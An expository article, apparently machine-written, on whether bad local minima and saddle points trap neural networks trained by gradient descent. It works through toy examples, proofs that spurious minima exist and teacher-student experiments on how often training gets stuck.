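# Do bad local minima and saddle points matter when neural networks are trained by gradient descent?

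## Loss functions, critical points and the argument that saddles can be escaped

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum on, usually through a fixed nonlinear function. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs correct on a set of examples. It almost always starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces the error fastest.

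Gradient descent can fail in two ways. It can settle at weights where every small change increases the error, even though far better weights exist elsewhere, or it can become very slow where the error function is nearly flat. Theorists have proved that the error functions of neural networks contain both kinds of points, yet large networks usually train without visible trouble. A common explanation is that most of these points are saddle points, which always have a direction that reduces the error, and that randomness and momentum help training find it.

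### The loss and the rules that reduce it

The number that training tries to reduce is the *loss*. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ, it is the average error

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w)).

Here w is the list of all weights, f(x; w) is the network's output for input x, and ℓ measures the error on a single example, often as the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Once the examples are fixed, L depends only on the weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, compared L to a hilly landscape over the space of weight values, and *loss landscape* is now the standard term. The comparison is limited because the landscape has one horizontal direction for each weight, and a typical network already had hundreds of millions of weights in 2015.

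*Gradient descent* uses the gradient ∇L(w), the list of slopes of the loss in each weight. It repeats the update

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ),

where η, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number. With infinitely small steps the jumps merge into a smooth path, the *gradient flow*, which is often easier to analyse.

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through every example. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch B of examples:

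wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L_B(wₜ).

The minibatch estimate of the gradient is correct on average but has a random error at each step. This error is the "noise" in most explanations of why training works. Full-batch training has no such noise because it uses every example at every step.

*Momentum* adds a fraction β of the previous move to each new one:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) + β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁).

With momentum, if the slope stays the same for many steps, the steps grow to 1/(1−β) times their ordinary length, which is ten times for the common choice β = 0.9. Weights that reach a flat spot with some speed also keep moving for a while after the gradient vanishes.

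### What the gradient and the Hessian reveal

Wherever the gradient is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss. The difficulty lies at a *critical point*, where the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent stands still. The surroundings of such a point depend on the *Hessian* H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a small displacement d from a critical point w,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ½ dᵀHd.

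The Hessian has a set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each gives the curvature of the loss in that direction. Moving a distance s from a critical point along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½λs². The loss rises both ways along the eigenvector if λ is positive and falls both ways if λ is negative. If λ is zero, the change depends on third or higher derivatives.

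A *local minimum* is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. It is *spurious* if the loss is lower somewhere else. A *saddle* is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. It is a *strict saddle* if the Hessian there has at least one negative eigenvalue. If the Hessian has none, it is a *degenerate saddle*, and a direction of descent can be detected only from higher derivatives.

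Terminology varies. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) calls the degenerate kind "non-strict". *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?* (2017) calls a saddle "degenerate" if its Hessian has zero eigenvalues as well as positive and negative ones. Such a saddle is strict under the definitions above, which require only one negative eigenvalue.

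### Two toy networks

Take the smallest possible network with one hidden layer: one input, one hidden unit, one output, no nonlinear function. Its weights are a and b, and its output for input x is abx. Train it on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is

½(ab − 1)².

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) use the same loss, up to the factor ½, as their simplest example in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*. The gradient vanishes only on the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and at the origin, where it is ½. At the origin the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −1 in both other entries, so its eigenvalues are +1, in the direction a = −b, and −1, in the direction a = b. The origin is therefore a strict saddle. Near the origin, the loss rises along a = −b, where setting a = t and b = −t gives ½(1 + t²)², and falls along a = b, where setting both weights to t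 gives ½(1 − t²)².

Close to this saddle, each step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies the part of the displacement along a = b by about 1.1 and the part along a = −b by about 0.9. Any nonzero displacement along a = b, the downhill direction, therefore grows exponentially. Gradient descent converges to the origin only if it starts exactly on the line a = −b, and a random start has zero probability of landing there.

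Now add a second hidden layer, again with one unit. The loss becomes

½(abc − 1)².

The origin is a degenerate saddle. Every second derivative is zero there, so all three eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero. Setting a = b = c = t gives ½(1 − t³)², which is roughly ½ − t³ for small t, so the loss falls as t increases from zero and rises as t becomes negative.

This difference affects training speed. If the one-hidden-layer network starts at a = b = 0.01, a single step with η = 0.1 makes both weights about 10% larger. If the deeper one starts at a = b = c = 0.01, the same step makes its weights only about 0.1% larger, because the gradient there is of order t² instead of t. The deeper network's loss stays just under ½ for hundreds of steps before it drops. A stretch like this, in which the loss hardly falls for a while and then starts falling again, is called a *plateau*.

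Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions, behave at the origin as the toy networks do, whatever their width and depth. In *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?*, Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain that the Hessian at the origin has a negative eigenvalue with one hidden layer and is zero with two or more. The saddle gets flatter with every layer, because a descent direction first appears in the second derivative with one hidden layer, in the third with two and in the fourth with three.

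Neither toy loss has a spurious local minimum, but changing the hidden unit of the smaller network can create them. If that unit's value passes through the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), the function max(0, z) that many modern networks use, the loss becomes ½(b·max(0, a) − 1)². Wherever a is negative, the output is 0 and the loss is ½, and no small change to either weight alters that. Since the loss is zero at a = b = 1, every point of that flat region is a spurious local minimum by the definition above.

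### Existence, reach and escape

Arguments about bad critical points often conflate three questions: whether such a point exists, whether training reaches it, and whether training, once near it, leaves in a practical amount of time. A proof about one does not settle the others.

In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) showed that training can get stuck at a high loss from one starting point even when it reaches a low loss from the usual random weights. They trained a network with ReLU units on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. From random weights, the loss fell from 4.5963 to 0.0061. When they started the network from weights that made it reproduce a simple linear classifier, the loss went from 1.5702 to 1.5699 and stayed there.

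Whether training reaches a saddle and whether it escapes one are also separate questions. Achour and colleagues placed a linear network of depth 5 near a saddle and trained it with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The loss dropped quickly when the saddle was strict, but when it was degenerate the loss typically stayed on a plateau for many passes through the data. Someone watching only the loss curve could have mistaken the plateau for the best the network could do and stopped the run.

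Sun and colleagues split the gap between a run's final loss and the lowest possible loss into the part that unlimited training time would remove and the part that would remain. A plateau adds to the first part and a spurious local minimum to the second, which more computing time cannot reduce.

### The received view

For a long time, the prevailing view was that training would often get trapped in bad local minima. Sun and colleagues trace this worry back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, early critics of neural networks, who doubted that getting trapped was as rare as enthusiasts supposed. LeCun and colleagues recall that in the late 1990s most of the machine-learning community had given up on neural networks, partly because it believed simple gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima. They concluded in 2015 that "poor local minima are rarely a problem with large networks",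 a remark Goldblum and colleagues quote as something the field generally accepts.

The reason LeCun and colleagues gave is less familiar than the remark. They wrote that the landscape is full of saddles with only a few downward directions, nearly all at a similar loss, so it hardly matters which one training gets stuck at. On that account, training may well stop at a saddle, and the saddle is good enough. *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?* goes further, proposing that successful networks do converge at saddles.

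The escape argument reaches the same reassuring conclusion from a different claim, that training does not stop at saddles. Its premises come from several papers and form the following chain.

1. *The bad critical points of large networks are mostly saddles.* Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, made the case by analogy with random functions of many variables. A local minimum needs the loss to curve upward in every direction at once, and at high loss the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of directions. The premise would fail if a sizeable share of the high-loss critical points of large networks turned out to have no way down.

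2. *These saddles are strict.* The toy network with two hidden layers already shows that this is not automatic. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that in deep linear networks every local minimum is global, and that saddles without any negative Hessian eigenvalue exist from two hidden layers on. Evidence that ordinary training passes close to such degenerate saddles would refute the premise in the form the argument needs.

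3. *Noise and momentum leave strict saddles quickly.* Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, proved that SGD with added random noise gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, if the function meets their strict-saddle conditions. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, showed that even plain gradient descent with a small step size has probability zero of converging to a given strict saddle from a random start. To refute the premise, one would have to exhibit strict saddles in real networks that hold up noisy or momentum training for longer than its budget of steps.

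4. *So the pathologies do not matter in practice.* Ordinary training runs that end at a high loss, or take far longer than they should, because of a spurious minimum or a saddle would refute this.

The theorems behind premise 3 prove less than people use them to claim. Ge and colleagues assume positive curvature in every direction at each local minimum. The toy loss ½(ab − 1)² violates this assumption because its minima form a curve along which the loss is flat. Lee and colleagues' result allows this flatness, but it concerns where gradient descent ends up and does not bound how long it takes to get there.

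The step to the conclusion also has a gap, even if the first three premises hold. When most critical points are saddles, some spurious minima can still remain, and their number matters less than the size of their *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting points from which training ends in them. More training runs could end in one spurious minimum with a wide basin than in a million with tiny basins.

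Dauphin and colleagues supplied a premise of the argument but did not accept its conclusion. They thought saddles were the main obstacle to training, since the plateaus around them slow gradient descent and look like local minima, and they designed a new algorithm to get past them. Two years later, Lee and colleagues judged saddles to be of little concern.

The ease of training large networks is weaker evidence for the argument that saddles can be escaped than it looks, because there are other possible explanations. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) attributes much of this ease to network design. It says that ReLUs made deep networks easy to train with SGD, and that pre-training matters much less for optimisation now that networks have ReLUs and residual connections, which let a signal skip over layers. If design choices like these keep training away from the bad regions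 of the loss surface, then a smooth training run is little evidence of how well gradient descent would cope inside them.

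## Proofs that bad local minima exist

Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum of a deep linear network is global, but networks with nonlinear units can have bad local minima. The standard counterexample sets the weights of a ReLU network so that it computes the best linear fit to the data and still computes a linear function after any small change to the weights. No nearby network then fits the data better, even if a nonlinear function would fit it much better.

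### A worked example

Take three examples with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1, and let the loss be the mean squared error. The network has one input, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = v₁·max(0, a₁x + b₁) + v₂·max(0, a₂x + b₂) + c.

The weights b₁, b₂ and c are *biases*, which do not multiply any input. Two units can fit the data perfectly, because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. The best straight line is the constant 2/3. It misses the targets by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so its mean squared error is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9.

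A ReLU unit is *active* on an example if the sum it receives is positive, in which case it outputs that sum unchanged. Let a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1, b₁ = b₂ = 2, v₁ = v₂ = 1 and c = −10/3. On the three examples, the first unit receives 1, 2 and 3, and the second receives 3, 2 and 1. Both are active on all three, so the network's output on each is (x + 2) + (−x + 2) − 10/3 = 2/3.

Now change all seven weights a little. As long as each of a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ moves by less than ½, both units stay active on every example. The network then computes a straight line px + q on the data, with p = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ and q = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + c, and its loss is

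L = 2/9 + (q − 2/3)² + (2/3)p².

No values of p and q bring the loss below 2/9, so the chosen weights are a local minimum. For instance, increasing a₁ from 1 to 1.1 makes p = 0.1 and raises the loss from 0.2222 to 0.2289. The minimum is spurious because |x| has a loss of zero.

The output of a ReLU unit has a kink where the sum it receives crosses zero, at x = −b/a. In the example the kinks lie at −2 and 2, outside the data. The network can fit better than the straight line only if a kink lies strictly between −1 and 1. Until a kink enters that interval, the loss depends only on p and q, so at the minimum the gradient does not move a kink inward.

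Adding units does not remove the minimum at 2/9. If the network has a thousand units, all active on all three examples, p becomes the sum of the products vⱼaⱼ, and q becomes the sum of the products vⱼbⱼ, plus c. The formula for L in terms of p and q stays the same.

### How general the construction is

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, proved that this construction works for almost any dataset. They assume squared error, one output, one hidden layer with at least two ReLU-like units, and distinct inputs that no linear model fits perfectly. The network then has infinitely many spurious local minima, each with the same loss as the best linear fit. To construct one, they make one unit compute the linear fit, add a bias large enough to keep every unit active, subtract that bias at the output, and set the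 other units' output weights to zero. Multiplying the first layer by any positive number and dividing the output weight by the same number gives another such minimum.

"ReLU-like" includes functions with slope 1 on one side of zero and 1.001 on the other, so the guarantee for linear networks fails with even the slightest nonlinearity. Yun and colleagues also point out that the region of parameter space where all units are active on all examples has positive volume at any width.

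It is easier to prove that the linear fit is a local minimum than to prove that the network can do better. Yun and colleagues proved the latter by constructing a better network by hand. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) gives a more general proof using the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that sums of enough nonlinear units can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. With one hidden layer and squared error, the argument goes as follows.

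1. Suppose that the linear fit were the best the network could do. One unit can compute the linear fit alone, which leaves another unit free.
2. Adding a small multiple of the free unit's output, positive or negative, could then never lower the loss. This is possible only if the errors of the linear fit are uncorrelated with the output of every possible unit.
3. Sums of units can approximate anything, including the errors themselves. The errors would have to be uncorrelated with themselves, and therefore zero.
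4. The linear model would then fit the data perfectly, which the theorem excludes.

In the worked example, the free unit can compute max(0, x). Adding a third of this to the constant 2/3 removes the error at x = 1 and lowers the loss from 2/9 to 5/27 (0.222 to 0.185). The network can thus compute the constant 2/3 both with weights at a local minimum and with weights from which the loss falls immediately, so the function it computes does not determine whether training is stuck.

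The theorem covers networks of any depth with one output and at least two units in every hidden layer. It holds for any sensible differentiable loss, any target that is not linear, and any continuous nonlinear unit with a straight segment somewhere. Christof and Kowalczyk also show that, with m weights and d inputs, the minima form a set of dimension at least m − d − 1. The worked example has m = 7 and d = 1, and its minima match this bound. They form a five-dimensional set, since the seven weights have to satisfy only p = 0 and q = 2/3. If the units have a constant segment, as ReLUs do, there is a larger set of minima, of dimension at least m − 1, on which the network's output is the same for every input.

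Adding width also does not always remove spurious minima in *teacher-student problems*, where a student network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed teacher network. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) contains a proof, checked in Lean, that a student with three ReLU units can have a spurious local minimum and that one remains at every larger width. Splitting one of the three units into several that point in the same direction and share its weight still gives a local minimum.

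### Smooth units and data chosen to fit

The linear trick works for units with a straight segment. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to between 0 and 1, has no straight segment, and the proofs for such units rely more heavily on the choice of data.

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996) showed in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the squared error of a single logistic unit with d inputs can have ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ separate local minima on n examples, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Ten examples with two inputs can give 25 minima, and a thousand examples with a hundred inputs can give 10¹⁰⁰.

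One weight w and two examples from the paper are enough to show how a bad local minimum arises. The first example has input 10 and target 0.55, and the second has input 0.7 and target 0.25. The first fits best at a weight just above 0 and the second at about −1.57. When w is below about −0.5, the unit's output for input 10 is practically zero and hardly changes, so the first example has almost no effect on the gradient. The summed error therefore has a good minimum of about 0.06 near w = 0 and a bad one of about 0.30 near w = −1.57. With d inputs, if each example uses only one of them, each weight has its own minima, and the total number of minima is the product of the numbers for each weight.

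These minima depend on how well the unit can fit the data and on the choice of loss. Auer and colleagues proved that if some weights fit all the examples exactly, the only minima are global. Replacing the squared error with the entropic loss, which suits the logistic function, makes the loss of a single logistic unit convex, so every minimum is global whatever the data.

Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest datasets that trap a network. One of their examples has ten points in the plane and a network with two hidden logistic units and nine weights. At the bad minimum, the loss is 0.578 and the network classifies 40% of the points correctly, while other weights reach a loss of 0.382 and classify 80% correctly. All nine eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive at the bad minimum, which confirms that it is a minimum.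 To find the dataset, they fixed the weights and ran gradient descent on the data points until the gradient with respect to the weights vanished. This was hard because starting from a random dataset almost always produced a saddle.

Five points are enough to give a single ReLU unit a bad local minimum: (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The unit can fit the first three points perfectly and output zero for the other two, for a summed squared error of 18. Fitting only the last point gives 14, but no small change to the weights of the first fit lowers its error. Unlike in the three-point example, the unit here is active on only some of the points, and a different set would give a lower error.

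Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, dealt with smooth units in networks of any width and depth. Let r be the list of the network's errors (output minus target) on all examples, and Δ the change in its outputs after a small change of the weights. The summed squared error then changes by

‖Δ‖² + 2⟨r, Δ⟩,

where ⟨r, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The point is a local minimum if ⟨r, Δ⟩ is never negative. In the linear construction it is always exactly zero. For smooth units, Ding, Li and Sun chose weights for which Δ consists mainly of a constant part, a part linear in the inputs and a quadratic part, some of whose coefficients can have only one sign. They then chose the targets so that r is uncorrelated with the constant and linear parts, and so that the quadratic part can only add to the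 loss.

This works for almost all inputs, for any unit whose activation function has a suitably curved stretch, however short, and for any network with at least two units in its last hidden layer. It refuted an older theorem that a network with one hidden layer of logistic units, and at least as many units as examples, has no spurious minima. A survey had listed that theorem among the main results of the field.

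In the general theorem, the targets depend so closely on the inputs that, for given inputs, they form a set of measure zero, and targets drawn at random would never fall in it. Ding and colleagues reply that the older theorem claimed to hold for any targets, so one exception disproves it. For networks with one input and one hidden layer of logistic units, trained on more than five examples, they proved that the targets that produce bad local minima have positive measure. The general theorem also requires more than d²/2 + 3d/2 examples for d inputs. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, so the theorem would require about 4.7 million images, but the training set has 50,000. Ding and colleagues also showed that, with only one or two examples, sufficiently wide networks with many common kinds of unit have no spurious minima.

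### Minima with a level way out

Even when extra units fail to remove these minima, they can create a path to a better fit along which the loss never rises. In the worked example, v₂ first falls to 0 while a₁ and c change to keep the output at 2/3. The second unit then has no effect on the output, so its kink can move from 2 to 0 without changing the loss. Raising v₂ again then lowers the loss. Gradient descent does not follow this path, because the gradient stays zero until the second unit's kink has moved in among the data.

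Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, call a connected set of local minima *non-attracting* if there are weights arbitrarily close to it from which a path leads to a loss below that of the set without the loss ever rising. They illustrate this with the function x²(1 − y²). Every point with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 is a local minimum with value 0. A path can follow x = 0 until y is just above 1, where a small step in x makes the function negative.

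Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that regions of spurious local minima with a way out that involves no climbing exist in deep networks with smooth, bounded units, even when one layer has at least as many units as there are examples. They also proved that in networks this wide, if no later layer is narrower than both its neighbours, every spurious local minimum belongs to such a region. In these networks, a path that never climbs therefore leads from every spurious local minimum to lower loss, but plain gradient descent can still stop at a minimum inside the region. Petzka and Sminchisescu expect SGD to escape eventually because its noise makes it drift along the level directions to the region's edge, but their theorems do not bound how long this takes.

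### Starting real classifiers in a bad minimum

In 2019 Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the construction would trap ordinary image classifiers. They first extended it to networks with any number of fully connected ReLU layers and any continuous loss. The first layer holds the weights of a linear classifier plus a large bias, the middle layers pass their inputs through unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the bias. Every local minimum of the linear classifier therefore gives a local minimum of the deep network.

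They trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 that reached 40.5% test accuracy, then copied it into a deeper network in this way. As the previous section reported, further training left the loss at 1.57. Afterward, every unit was still active on every training image. They estimated that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was positive, which is consistent with a true local minimum.

They also tried starts that do not imitate a linear classifier but merely have unusual biases:

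| Network and data | Ordinary start | All biases raised by 20 | Biases random between −50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 2.330 | 2.315 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 2.307 | 2.303 |

The numbers are losses after training. ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier with 18 layers and residual connections. A classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303, so these networks ended up no better than one that ignores the image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a ResNet-18 that started with raised biases also ended with a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.605, compared with 0.0003 from an ordinary start.

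The runs with unusual biases are weaker evidence for spurious minima than the run that began at the linear classifier. Their losses are well above 1.57, so the networks did not settle at the linear fit that the theorem describes. For ResNet-18, Goldblum and colleagues reported only the loss and the size of the gradient, and the gradient is also tiny near a saddle or on a plateau. One of their ResNet-18 runs started with all weights at zero, where the toy networks of the previous section have a saddle, and its loss stayed at 2.303.

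Smaller biases did much less harm. When they drew the biases for the fully connected network between −10 and 10, they had to switch off momentum to get a poor result, and even then the loss fell to 0.22. They also found that the minimum copied from the linear classifier was much sharper than the point ordinary training reached, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 114,000 against 24. They suggest that sharp minima take up little of the weight space, which would help explain why ordinary training does not find them. This inference needs care because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing what it computes.

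They concluded that bad minima are more common than people believed, and that networks avoid them because researchers have spent years tuning initialisations and optimisers. The experiment supports the first claim, at least for unusual starting points. They did not test the second, for example by checking which older initialisations fail.

### Whether ordinary starts lead there

Proving that a bad minimum exists does not establish how large its basin of attraction is. In the worked example, suppose each unit's a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The kink at −b/a lies between −1 and 1 exactly when |b| < |a|, which happens half the time. A network with m units therefore has probability 1/2ᵐ of starting with no kink among the data, and so as a straight line on the data. That probability is one in four for two units, about one in a thousand for ten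 and less than one in 10³⁰ for a hundred, although the bad minimum exists at each of these widths. The calculation covers only the start of training, which can still move kinks into or out of the range of the data.

Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, found the same pattern for data like that used by Auer and colleagues. They divided the space of weights into regions according to which units are active on which examples, and judged the starting region by its best point. For a single ReLU unit, the chance of starting in a good region shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs d. For a network with n hidden units, the chance of starting in a bad region is at most 2d(3/4)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% with 1,000 inputs and 50 units. Safran and Shamir stress that these results concern only the geometry of the loss, because gradient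 descent can leave the region in which it starts.

Some proofs show that training itself can end in a bad minimum. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a short one for a single ReLU unit. If two training inputs x₁ and x₂ have a negative inner product whose absolute value is less than the squared length of x₂, and the unit starts active on only some of the examples, then gradient descent with a small enough step size never fits x₁. The two conditions on the inputs hold with constant probability when the inputs are random and high-dimensional.

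Making a network wider does not prevent every trap of this kind. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, analysed networks with one input and one hidden layer, initialised in a common way with random weights and zero biases. Because the biases are zero, all the kinks start at x = 0. The output weights then learn much faster than the hidden ones, so the network quickly fits the best straight line on each side of zero. The remaining gradient is too small to move the kinks as far as the examples.

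Gradient descent can fail to fit a dataset of six points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). The best line on each side of x = 0 is the constant zero, which has a mean squared error of 2, although six units could fit the points exactly. Holzmüller and Steinwart proved that, with a small enough step size, the probability that gradient descent never gets the error below 2 approaches one as the network gets wider. This happens because the kinks move less in a wider network. Their experiments found similar behaviour with SGD.

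Here the data must again meet a special condition, that the best-fitting lines on the two sides of zero pass close to the origin. Any one-dimensional dataset without an input at exactly zero can be made to meet it by adding three well-chosen points. The initialisation matters just as much. Holzmüller and Steinwart recommend scattering the kinks at random and letting the first layer learn faster. In a similar setting, other researchers had already proved that gradient descent reaches a global minimum when the network has far more units than examples.

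*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) found its spurious minima by running gradient descent on teacher-student problems, so at least some starting points lead to them. Width also matters in these problems. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that giving the student more units than the teacher makes training end in spurious minima less often.

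## How often small networks get trapped

In a teacher-student problem, a student network with at least as many units as its teacher can match it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero and any run that settles above zero has failed to reach a global minimum. Safran and Shamir used this in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) to measure how often gradient descent from ordinary random weights ends in a spurious minimum. The frequency ranged from never to almost always, depending on the widths of the two networks.

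### The problem and the computer proof

Their teacher has k ReLU units and computes

[v₁·x]₊ + [v₂·x]₊ + … + [vₖ·x]₊,

where [z]₊ stands for max(0, z) and vⱼ is the vector of input weights of unit j. The units have no biases, and every output weight is 1. The vectors vⱼ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The student has the same form, with n units and weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. Its loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over all inputs from a standard normal distribution and not over a finite dataset. In this problem, "extra" units are units beyond the teacher's k.

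The average has an exact formula. If θ is the angle between w and v, the average of [w·x]₊[v·x]₊ is

(‖w‖‖v‖/2π)·(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

Expanding the square turns the loss into a sum of such terms, so a computer can calculate the loss, gradient and Hessian without sampling error.

Gradient descent gets close to a critical point but almost never reaches one exactly, so a tiny gradient does not prove that a minimum is nearby. Safran and Shamir used a five-step argument to prove that there were minima near the points gradient descent reached.

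1. They ran gradient descent until the gradient for each unit had a norm of at most 10⁻⁹, and kept the end points whose loss was clearly above zero.
2. At each of these points they computed guaranteed bounds, in arithmetic without rounding errors: the gradient has norm at most ε, every Hessian eigenvalue is at least λ > 0, and the third derivative in any direction is at most B nearby.
3. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least −εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6. If ε is small enough, this is positive at some tiny distance r.
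4. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre. The lowest point of the ball must lie strictly inside it, which makes it a local minimum.
5. The loss cannot fall to zero within so small a ball, so the minimum is spurious.

In the smallest case, where each network has six units, r is about 10⁻⁷, λ is 0.0047 and the loss is 0.025. The proof covers every width from 6 to 20 when the two networks are equally wide, and most of the cases where the student has one extra unit. It also extends to inputs of any higher dimension. In high dimensions, it holds for nearly all teachers with random weight vectors, because such vectors are almost perpendicular.

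### A thousand runs per size

To see how often training ends in these minima, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20. These are the shares of runs that provably ended next to a spurious minimum, for some of the sizes:

| Teacher units | Student of equal width | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
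| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94.0% | not run |

Below six units, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. With two or more extra units, no run got trapped at any size. With a thousand runs per size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at each size, and the results for one extra unit suggest that larger teacher networks may need more extra units.

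The trapped students fit the teacher quite well. With 20 units, a student that always output the teacher's average value would have a loss of about 3.4. The trapped runs had an average loss of 0.033, about 1% of that. These minima are much better than the ones in the previous section, where a network ended up no better than a straight line or a constant.

### Units that point the wrong way

At the six-unit minimum, the student is stuck with five units that each nearly match a different teacher unit, with a component of 0.987 along it. The sixth points roughly against the remaining teacher unit, v₁, with a component of −0.60.

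A flipped unit does less damage than one might expect, because

[z]₊ = z/2 + |z|/2,

and the half |z|/2 is the same for z and −z. If the other five units matched perfectly and the sixth were exactly −v₁, the student's output would differ from the teacher's only by the linear term v₁·x. The loss would be ½.

The other five units can supply most of this missing linear term by tilting towards v₁. At the minimum, each has a component of 0.308 along v₁. Together with the flipped unit's −0.60, these add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. The tilt slightly worsens each unit's match with its own teacher unit, but it lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.025. Because the other units now supply most of the linear term, a small turn of the flipped unit in the right direction no longer lowers the loss.

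Huang and colleagues found that this pattern organises the minima into families, according to how many student units point against the teacher. They reduced the training dynamics to equations for the inner products between weight vectors, and solved these for each number of flipped units. The solutions predict a few separate loss values. When they ran the dynamics from 10,000 random starts, the final losses clustered tightly around these values. With a 17-unit teacher, the runs ended as follows:

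| Flipped units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The columns do not all add up to 100%, and in the middle column about 19% of the runs fall outside the listed rows.

A second table in the same paper, comparing training rules, gives plain gradient descent with 19 student units a success rate of 77.50% instead of 99.63%, or 99.48% if the output weights also learn. The paper does not explain the gap. Unfinished runs may account for it, since a separate count for 18 student units has 5.62% of runs reaching no minimum. Safran and Shamir's experiments support the higher figure. They found no failures in 1,000 runs at this size, whereas a 22.5% failure rate would have produced about 225. Even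 at the higher figure, roughly one run in 280 gets trapped with two extra units.

The two groups' results agree closely when the student and teacher networks have the same width, with 94.0% and 94.76% of runs trapped at 20 units. They agree less well when the student has one extra unit. With a 17-unit teacher, 36.88% of the runs by Huang and colleagues ended in a spurious minimum, compared with 20.9% in the older experiment.

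Several changes to the training rule did not help at equal widths. When the output weights were also trained, the success rate was 13.24%. Online SGD, which draws a new example at every step, follows the same path as gradient flow when the inputs have many dimensions and the step size is small, so its noise does not help it escape these minima. Forcing the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and equal in length makes the compensation impossible, and the families disappear, but none of those runs reached the global minimum, and their final losses were between 0.18 and 0.30.

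The choice of unit makes a difference. Flipped units also appeared with a leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 instead of zero for negative sums, but none appeared in a few runs with units shaped like the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. This fits the explanation above, because the error function changes sign when its input does, so a flipped unit is wrong on every input and staying flipped does not reduce the error.

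### Why one extra unit helps

A minimum of a narrow network reappears in every wider one, because a unit can split into two without changing the function. For example, a ReLU unit with weights w can split into two units with weights αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. The two new units add up to the old one, so the loss stays the same.

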